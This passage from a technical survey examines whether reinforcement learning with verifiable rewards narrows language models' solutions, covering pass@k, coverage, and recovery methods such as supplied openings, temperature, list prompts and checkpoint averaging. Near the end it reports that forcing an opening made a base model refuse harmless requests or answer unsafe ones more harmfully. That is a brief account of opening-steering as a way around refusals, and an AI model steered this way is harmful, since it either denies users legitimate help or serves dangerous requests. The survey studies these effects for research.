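|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
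| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 training steps raised accuracy by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

Even in this paper, the base model doesn't always overtake the trained model when many samples are allowed. Yue and colleagues trained on Omni-MATH problems with six reinforcement learning algorithms. On held-out Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 percent, and three of the six algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model's 69.1. On MATH500, all six scored slightly above the base model's 96.2 percent. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k a little, while adding a small KL penalty left single-answer accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

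On new problems, models trained with each of the six algorithms still had single-answer accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. They were far from reliably solving the problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

### Raising the temperature closes only part of the gap

If the trained model trails only because its entropy is low, sampling it at a higher temperature should let it catch up. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC 2023, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but still trailed the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

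A higher temperature makes rare choices more likely, whether they are good or bad. Suppose each outcome in the earlier quadratic example, at 99 percent accuracy, is a single choice. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would then increase the probability of completing the square from 4 to 10 percent, but it would also increase the probability of a wrong answer from 1 to 4 percent. Entropy would rise without restoring the balance the model had before training.

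In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that some RLVR models had higher average token entropy than the models they started from, but their final answers were more concentrated.

### Were the solutions already in the base model?

Beyond reporting pass@k curves, Yue and colleagues argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, and that training only made it easier to sample. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so this claim is trivially true unless "present" means that the base model would write such a solution within a realistic number of samples.

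Their evidence is a test of perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A low value means that a model assigns a text high probability. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and had the 7B base model and its trained version each write 16 answers to each problem. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers, which means the trained model's answers resembled those the base model was already most likely to write.

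Two problems are weak evidence for a general claim. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it doesn't give the chance of solving a problem. For example, a 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. The relevant quantity is the combined probability of all correct solutions, which pass@k measures directly.

Before and after RLVR, Wu and colleagues measured a small model's perplexity on solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its perplexity on Sonnet's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12 for AIME 2024 problems it had stopped solving, and fell from 1.65 to 1.38 for OlympiadBench problems it had newly solved. The changes in which problems the model solved were therefore accompanied by changes in the probability it assigned to the reasoning in those solutions.

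Yue and colleagues got a different result from distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's solutions. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well ahead of the original at every k. They conclude that distillation can teach a model reasoning it lacks, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already samples.

Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on one dataset of about 103,000 problems, once with SFT and once with DAPO. With 256 samples per problem, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41 percent of problems with one sample and 55 percent with 256, while the SFT model went from 36 percent to 67 percent.

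This is compatible with the Olmo 3 finding that SFT on the outputs of two teacher models removed most of the variety. Pass@k counts only solved problems, so it can rise while a model solves each one in fewer ways.

### Lucky guesses

Automatic grading in mathematics usually checks only the final answer, so a wrong argument that ends in the right number counts as a success. Such successes become more likely as the number of samples grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program that guessed at random would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64 percent of the time. A base model that guesses more widely than its trained version could therefore benefit more from many samples without reasoning any better.

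*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, using an 8B reasoning model to judge the reasoning. Because the judge makes mistakes, it checks each solution several times, and the paper reports results when at least one check, most checks, or all checks must approve the reasoning.

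The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues reported their 9-point gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too unlike DAPO's training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

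They also argue that a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10 percent of the time, and the model reasons soundly in one attempt out of five. The average reward is then 0.26. GRPO gives a sound attempt an expected advantage of about +1.5 and a flawed one about −0.4, so training favors sound reasoning. This argument covers only problems that the model sometimes solves during training, so it doesn't rule out losses on others.

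Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of its samples, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes get right without reasoning. On the hardest of the remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution to 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to 4 of 6.

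The two papers use different models as well as different methods, and DAPO-32B is much stronger on AIME than the 7B model whose solutions Yue and colleagues read. Lucky guesses probably explain much of how the 32B base model catches up on AIME, but not why the base model overtakes the reasoning-trained one in programming. A program has to pass a whole set of tests, and guessing one that works is close to impossible.

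CoT-Pass@K modestly changes the objective from correct answers to correct answers with sound reasoning. On AIME, the model trained for correct answers also did better than its base model on this new objective. This suggests that swapping objectives can work when the new one is closely related to the old one.

### Longer training

Another objection is that most RLVR runs stop too soon. Nvidia researchers trained a model with their ProRL method for thousands of steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, instruction following and puzzles. According to Wen and colleagues' summary of the argument, earlier experiments had often trained on one subject and stopped before real exploration began. ProRL reported new patterns of reasoning after long training, but also some loss in pass@k.

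Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that narrowing and widening could be two stages of one process. Suppose that at some point in a solution, a common next step leads to a correct answer 60 percent of the time, a rare one does so 90 percent of the time, and all others never do. At first, training mostly replaces the failing steps with the common one, because the model hardly ever samples the rare one. Once the failing steps are gone, the average success rate is just above 60 percent. The common step is now slightly below average and the rare one well above it, so training begins to shift probability toward the rare step.

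The second stage can begin only if the model still samples the rare step and that step works better. If two methods are equally reliable, the second stage never begins, because neither beats the average. Even if longer training helps a model solve more problems, this mechanism gives no reason to expect it to restore a second way of solving the same problem.

Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's models. For each trained model, they counted the questions that only it solved and the questions that only its starting model solved, using thousands of samples per question on most tasks. The table combines results for mathematics and other subjects.

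| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5B) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL v2 (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Long training did not reverse the loss. ProRL v2 stopped solving more than three questions for each new one it solved. On AIME 2024, the starting model reached 93.3 percent with 8,192 samples, while ProRL v1 reached 83.3 percent, a difference of three problems.

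However, ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model on three types of puzzle up to the largest number of samples tested. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL solved 96 percent with one sample and the starting model solved 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 samples. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led with one sample, at 28 percent to the starting model's 4 percent, but fell behind with 1,024 samples, at 30 percent to 40 percent.

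Losses and gains were much closer to equal for the larger models in the table. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 23 losses and 16 gains, an imbalance that would arise by chance about one time in six. The models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison can't show that size protects coverage. ProRL also started from a distilled model, so its comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to a post-trained model. The result might have been different with a raw base model.

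Extra computation can also be used to sample more answers per problem instead of training for more steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued training the ProRL v2 model, whose mathematics scores had leveled off after 3,000 steps and then declined. The scores rose again when they increased the number of sampled answers per problem from 16 to 512. Larger batches are more likely to include rare correct answers. An answer with a probability of 1 percent appears in 15 percent of batches of 16 but in 99 percent of batches of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens, very large batches raised the probability of all of them. Their tests of the language model measured benchmark scores but did not compare its pass@k with the starting model's.

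### Training on problems the model can already solve

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give the best account of why coverage falls. They attribute it to overtraining, which has little to do with whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

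During the run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16 to 64 percent. Training kept reinforcing the model's most likely solutions to these problems, which could hardly raise accuracy further but continued to concentrate probability on those solutions.

If the aim is a high pass@256, nearly all of this training is wasted. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k shows how much a small increase in a problem's success rate p adds to its pass@k:

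k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the per-sample success rate p, k(1 − p)^(k−1), is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8, the estimate after one success in eight attempts. A problem that the model solves one time in eight is practically certain to be solved within 256 samples, so only the problems with no successes leave much to gain.

Chen and colleagues tested this by training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of successes. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. In this experiment, each failure received a reward of −1, so training lowered the probability of the wrong answers that the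 model had tried and left more for answers that it hadn't.

A model can fail a problem eight times and still be able to solve it. If its success rate is 1 percent per sample, it has a 92 percent chance of failing all eight attempts, but also a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 samples. Some of the improvement may therefore come from preserving rare solutions that the base model already had.

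The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the 976 test problems. After two epochs of the ordinary run, the trained model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Chance explains some of these changes. If a problem's success rate had stayed the same, a single success across the two sets of 256 samples would be equally likely to fall in either set, and five successes would all fall in the later set only 3 percent of the time. Of the 38 problems gained, three had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 lost. So the evidence is much stronger for losses than for new abilities, although a few of the gains look real.

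As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each training problem using the formula above and the uncertainty about its success rate after eight attempts. Problems with no successes get about two-thirds of the total weight, and problems with four or more get none. The table compares BBG with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | BBG, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
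|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG's single-answer accuracy was 2 to 13 points higher than the base model's, and it lost nothing at 256 samples, so the usual loss is avoidable. The table is weaker evidence that a trained model can solve more problems than its base model when both are allowed many samples. At 256 samples, BBG only matched the base model on the first three benchmarks, and its 10-point lead on AIME amounts to three problems.

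Stopping training earlier recovers part of the loss in pass@256. With a related method that gives less weight to successes, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9 to 79.4 percent but lowered single-answer accuracy from 38.9 to 36.0 percent. That tradeoff would probably suit an operator who plans to select among many samples, but not one who shows users the first answer.

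### Larger models, teachers and agents

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't prevent the crossing within that range, since Yue and colleagues found one of their clearest gaps at 32B. The results give little basis for predicting the size of the gap in much larger commercial models, because developers combine many kinds of training in those models and outsiders usually have no base version to compare.

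The gap also varies among small models. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of which had already had some post-training. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by only 0.5 points on average across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

Their own method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per training problem to find problems at the limit of the smaller model's ability. A stronger model wrote solutions to twenty of these. The smaller model had first solved half of them after a little more than 32 samples and had just failed to solve the other half within 256. They then trained the smaller model on the solutions with SFT, followed by GRPO on a suitable range of problems. The result supports the claim that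 a trained model can outperform its starting model. It also fits the view of Yue and colleagues that new reasoning has to come from outside, since the stronger model supplied it.

An agent, meaning a model that acts over several steps with tools, has another outside source of information. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. More attempts can't make up for a missing second search, so the researchers varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

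On 100 questions of this kind, the trained agent did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt, scoring 33.5 percent compared with 36.3 percent. With 64 attempts, the trained agent solved 81 questions and the starting model solved 77, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. On MATH500, without the search tool, both models solved 84 of 100 problems.

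The difference on search questions comes from five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that favorable would occur about 11 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, but they also find that training mainly shifted probability among strategies the starting model already used. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the limits set by base models as "largely unbreached".

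The comparison with SFT is firmer. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 of the 100 test questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed one that the copy solved. SFT reduced coverage here but preserved or increased it in the mathematics experiment of Wu and colleagues, so its effect seems to depend on the number and content of the training examples.

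SFT also narrowed the range of searches the agent tried, while reinforcement learning slightly widened it. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model used about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the agent trained by reinforcement learning about 46, and the agent trained by SFT about 15. A new scorer that ranked attempts by how the agent searched would have roughly three times as many distinct sequences to choose from after reinforcement learning as after SFT.

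## Are the missing answers gone, or only rarely started?

An answer can disappear from a model's samples because the model can no longer produce it, or because the model almost never begins it. A model that always factors quadratic equations might still complete the square correctly if someone wrote the first line. In that case, an operator could bring the method back without retraining. Pass@k doesn't distinguish these cases because it counts only finished answers.

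Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated the two possibilities with a number puzzle called Countdown. Each puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target, and a solution must reach the target by arithmetic, using every number exactly once. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, one solution is 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and another is 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. The numbers combine in so few ways that a program can try them all and list every solution. Researchers can therefore see which solutions a model never writes, which they can't do for ordinary mathematics problems.

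### Coverage peaks after a little training

Zhou and Li measured solution coverage, the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appear at least once among the samples, averaged over puzzles. Solutions that differ only in the order of a sum or product count as one. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every 25 steps. They also tested public checkpoints from a GRPO run starting from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They sampled 320 answers per puzzle from each model.

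| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 7.6% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.5% | 21.8% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 75 | 12.9% | 48.2% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
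| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, coverage more than tripled in the first 50 steps and then fell by two-thirds, so a lightly trained model had a wider spread of usable solutions than the base model. The base model scored low partly because fewer than 3 percent of its outputs followed the required format. It may have tried a wider range of arithmetic than its score suggests, but a scorer that needs a readable answer couldn't have used those attempts. For the same reason, this run doesn't show the crossing that Yue and colleagues found between base and trained models. The base model stays behind the final model up to 256 samples, but the step-50 model beats the final one.

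Accuracy rose from 5.1 to 28.5 percent between steps 50 and 275, which is less than sixfold, although Zhou and Li write that it rose more than fiftyfold. Accuracy had peaked by step 150, and the last 125 steps lowered both accuracy and coverage. The GRPO run also had a stretch of training that did not reduce coverage. On a separate set of 300 puzzles with 64 samples each, accuracy rose from 14.2 percent at step 25 to 32.1 percent at step 100, while coverage rose from 35.8 to 38.5 percent. By step 450, accuracy had reached 51.6 percent and coverage had dropped to 25.8 percent.

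Even on the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, its coverage fell from 56.4 to 28.6 percent. It solved another 33 puzzles at step 50 but not at step 275, even with 2,048 samples per puzzle. The step-275 model never gave a properly formatted answer to any of those 33, so it's unclear whether it had lost the ability to do the arithmetic or just failed to finish in the right format.

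### Starting a route and completing it

Zhou and Li group solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operator. Both solutions to the example above share the opening "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through a given opening is then a product:

P(solve through the opening) = P(start with it) × P(complete a solution once started).

Training could reduce either factor. To see which one had changed, they first compared the probabilities that the models at steps 25 and 275 gave to each token in 1,530 valid solutions written by their puzzle-solving program. Up to the first operator, log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token, which made each token about 90 times less likely on average. After it, the fall was only 0.28 nats per token, which made each token about a quarter less likely. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token.

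The imbalance is smaller over a whole solution, because only about two tokens come before the first operator and about eleven come after it. In the PPO run, the total fall was 8.5 nats before the operator and 3.1 after, a ratio of less than three. Some of the early drop may also be due to wording, since the program wrote its solutions in a fixed style and the GRPO model already assigned their openings very low probability at step 25.

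A more direct test supplied the opening of a solution by ending the prompt with a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *" for the model to continue. The step-275 PPO model completed a solution with the chosen opening 1.8 percent of the time without the phrase and 21.2 percent with it. The step-50 model's rate with the phrase was only 11.3 percent. So training had made the model better at finishing solutions that it now rarely began on its own. In the GRPO run, supplying the opening raised the late model's rate from 10.4 to 18.8 percent.

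The rise from 1.8 to 21.2 percent looks less dramatic given that few steps remain in a Countdown puzzle after the first operation, and choosing them at random would reach the target about 7 percent of the time. On the 82 puzzles with four numbers, the model completed only 4.9 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for random steps. The starting figure was also unusually low, because with this prompt the late model solved the puzzle by any route only 6 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent in ordinary sampling. In the GRPO run, supplying an opening lowered the late model's chance of reaching any solution from 43.4 to 35.4 percent.

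The best evidence that routes survive comes from 28 openings that the PPO model used at least 5 percent of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the step-275 model completed a solution 52.9 percent of the time, about as often as the step-50 model (47.5 percent). On a broader set of 276 openings that the step-275 model never used, it completed only 8.7 percent. Routes that were once common seem easy to recover, but most others are hard to complete even when the opening is supplied.

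### Longer problems have more than one turning point

For ordinary mathematics problems, whose solutions can't all be listed, Zhou and Li treated the first completed calculation as the opening. In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find how many cookies a man baked last year, given how many he has now. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B worked backward from the final count in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The reasoning-trained version never did so in 64 answers, and it set up the same equation in 53 of them.

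When given a first calculation that only the base model had used, the trained model reached the right answer 85 percent of the time on GSM8K and 71 percent on MATH500. This is weaker evidence than the Countdown result, because the trained model gets most of these problems right anyway and could have returned to its usual method after the supplied line.

A very short opening can sometimes greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base version of Olmo 3 begin each answer with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, slightly above the 75 percent reached by a version trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised the probability of this opening from 14 to 65 percent. The predictions of the base and trained models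 differed most at the first two tokens and stayed close after that.

On harder problems, the opening explains less of the gain from training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. In sixteen answers, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average, and the reasoning-trained model used 3.2. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent of the accuracy that training had added. Letting the base model write, but substituting the trained model's top token at the roughly 4 percent of positions where the two models' top choices differed, recovered 90 percent. Most of the gain therefore depended on choices made after the opening.

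The combination also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 samples it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model might be due to chance. The combination requires running both models at every token.

### Higher temperature and different prompts

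If the model can still produce the missing answers but rarely starts them, an operator might recover them without further training. Zhou and Li compared several ways of doing this on 100 Countdown puzzles, drawing 64 samples for each.

| Change to the step-275 model | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt asks for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Forced change of first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
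| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Step-50 predictions mixed in during reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Late layers averaged with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half the samples drawn from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

They conclude that raising the temperature recovers little, which agrees with the entropy-matched test by Yue and colleagues. But it helped more in their wider set of trials. At a temperature of 2.0, with a filter that discards any token less than 5 percent as likely as the top one, coverage with 320 samples rose from 10.8 to 19.4 percent. Single-answer accuracy fell from 28.4 to 23.8 percent, but pass@64 rose from 37.7 to 46.7 percent. That is a good trade for an operator with a reliable scorer, even though coverage stays well below the step-50 model's 33.7 percent. The filter is essential at this temperature, since accuracy collapsed to 0.9 percent without it.

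Temperature may help less in open-ended writing. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models kept producing similar stories at high temperature. They attribute part of the similarity to the chat template, the fixed markers that software places around each turn of a conversation. These markers work somewhat like a supplied opening that every answer shares.

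Asking for a different method barely helped in Countdown, but Zhou and Li drew each sample separately, so the model had no record of the methods it had already used. Requesting several answers in one prompt lets the model see the answers it has already given. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each.

Their explanation starts with the people who rate answers. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to prefer the more typical one, meaning the one with higher probability under a base model. If this bias has strength α, training with a KL penalty of weight β raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With their estimate of 0.57 for α and a β of 0.1, a 3 to 2 ratio between the probabilities of two equally good jokes would become about 15 to 1. A request for one joke then nearly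 always gets the most typical joke, but a request for five gets a list of different jokes, because such a list is the most typical response.

Verbalized Sampling was tested on poems with the Tulu 3 family, whose developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. The base model scored 45.4 percent for variety of meaning. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO, whereas with Verbalized Sampling it stayed around 30 percent throughout. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling preserved 67 percent of the base model's variety, compared with 24 percent for ordinary prompts. Across several models and kinds of creative writing, it increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, though it lowered quality somewhat in smaller models.

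Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list, even without probabilities. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Probabilities made more difference for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested questions with many valid answers and found that simply asking for all of them worked about as well as Verbalized Sampling, or better. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it scored 93 percent for coverage with the plain request and 78 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

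List prompts may also work because describing a range of answers is easier for a model than sampling from it. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reviews several studies in which models described a probability distribution accurately but failed to sample from it. For best-of-N, each list item can serve as a separate candidate, so one request for five items yields five candidates. This suits jokes and short poems better than long proofs. Zhou and Li didn't try list prompts on Countdown, so the effect there on a model narrowed by reinforcement learning is unknown.

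### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

An operator who has an earlier copy of the model can also average its weights with the current ones. Dang, Baek and colleagues tried this in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) after finding that pass@k can fall during SFT, before any reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for ten passes through a set of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, single-answer accuracy kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then declined. In a related paper, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), they report that later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k.

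They explain the decline by how success rates spread across problems. As SFT continues, the model comes to solve some problems almost always and others almost never. If e is the average error rate and v is the variance of the success rates, then average pass@k is at most

1 − (e² + v)^(k/2).

With an average error rate of 50 percent and four samples, this ceiling is 94 percent when all problems are equally hard for the model. It drops to 75 percent when the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, though the true figure then is 50 percent. Longer SFT lowers e but raises v, and a higher temperature does the opposite.

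Dang and colleagues lowered both by averaging the weights of the final checkpoint equally with those of the checkpoint saved after the first pass through the data. The averaged model had better single-answer accuracy than the final model and better pass@k than the early one. It also did 5 to 7 percent better on MATH500 when a public reward model, which is an imperfect scorer, chose among the answers. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more varied data, SFT only slowed the growth of pass@k, and averaging still improved pass@k.

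How much a model narrows during SFT also depends on the training examples. Zhou and Li fine-tuned models on Countdown solutions and found that coverage rose from 47 percent with one solution per training puzzle to 77 percent with eight.

For the PPO model, they averaged only layers 20 to 28 with their step-50 versions, using settings chosen beforehand on 50 other puzzles. Coverage rose from 11.1 to 15.2 percent, a relative gain of 37 percent. Accuracy also rose, but that increase could be due to chance. Drawing half the samples from the step-50 model instead raised coverage to 21.1 percent, but that model's many wrong answers lowered accuracy to 16.1 percent. Mixing samples this way suits an operator whose scorer reliably rejects wrong answers. Both methods need a checkpoint from partway through training. Open projects such as Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 publish these checkpoints, but people who can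 use a model only through a paid service usually can't get them.

### What a scorer can reopen

A scorer that ranks finished answers has no influence on how they begin. If an opening never appears in 320 samples, its probability is very likely below 1 percent. Suppose the model would reach a solution from that opening 53 percent of the time, as with the 28 abandoned openings. Each sample then has less than a 0.5 percent chance of producing a solution that way, and best-of-N needs about 600 samples or more for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. If the system supplies the opening, four samples give the same 95 percent chance.

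A search procedure can use this advantage by choosing openings first and sampling continuations from each. Zhou and Li divided the late PPO model's attempts equally among the openings that lead to a solution. With the same total number of tokens, coverage was 7.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary resampling, and the chance of finding any solution was 14.8 points higher. The procedure gave no benefit at step 50, when the model still used many openings on its own.

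The experiment depended on a program that had already solved every puzzle, and a poor opening makes the model less likely to succeed. In another test, Zhou and Li added openings to the late model's failed attempts. The model then solved the puzzle 22.7 percent of the time after an opening that could lead to a solution, 11.7 percent with no opening, and 6.9 percent after an opening that could not.

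Countdown has few enough possible openings that a search can try them all, which isn't possible for an essay or a proof. A three-number puzzle has twelve openings, so trying each four times takes 48 samples. A four-number puzzle has sixteen, and at the 4.9 percent completion rate each would need about 60 samples, or nearly 1,000 in total.

Wang and colleagues offer one way to find good openings without knowing the answers. They took the 20 two-token openings that the base model was most likely to write, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems from every opening, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most. For Olmo 3, the chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings they tested. Agreement is a reasonable criterion when each problem has one right answer, but in a search for variety it would favor the wrong openings. A scorer for vividness would instead have to rate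 sample continuations from each opening.

The search can include unlikely openings, since *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that answers with rare first words were correct nearly as often as those with common ones. But the useful openings may not be obvious. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of Olmo 3's training data and retrained the model. When they made it begin with "Chicken", it solved 37 percent of MATH500 problems, compared with 2 percent for a model trained on the original text.

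Openings can also change an answer's purpose. In the same study, the Olmo 3 base model refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones when it was made to begin with "I'm sorry". When it was made to begin with "Okay," it refused less and gave more harmful answers to unsafe requests. Someone who replaces a scorer may therefore need to replace the opening too.

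## Does the narrowing stop a scorer from expressing a different objective?

The argument against objective swaps has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection can return only what the generator has sampled.
2. A post-trained generator's samples are much alike.
3. So a new scorer has little effect on what the system returns.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two claims. The claim about selection is true by definition for a single round of best-of-N with a fixed prompt. The claim about samples holds on average, although the loss of variety in Olmo 3 ranged from almost nothing in some RL-Zero models to about two-thirds in Think and Instruct. But measures of diversity describe how much samples differ in general, whereas a scorer needs them to differ in what it measures. For example, sixteen descriptions of a harbor can all show the same gulls and fishing boats and still range from 80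 words to 160. A scorer could easily select among them for brevity, but there would be almost no difference in originality to select for.

If a generator's scores under the new objective follow a bell curve, the expected score of the answer that best-of-N returns is

μ + c_N · σ,

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation and c_N depends only on the number of samples. It is 1.77 for 16 samples, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. Suppose a trained model's harbor descriptions average 120 words with a standard deviation of 20. The shortest of sixteen will then have about 85 words. If readers would rate the same descriptions 5 out of 10 for vividness, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the most vivid of sixteen will score about 5.2.

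A model's average score matters as well as its spread. Suppose a base model's descriptions average 3 for vividness, with a standard deviation of 1, ten times the trained model's. Its best of sixteen still scores only 4.8, and it needs about 50 samples to match the trained model. Sometimes no number of samples is enough. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) reports that a base model, V1.5-Base, proved no theorems at any number of samples, because Lean, the proof checker, accepts only complete, correct proofs.

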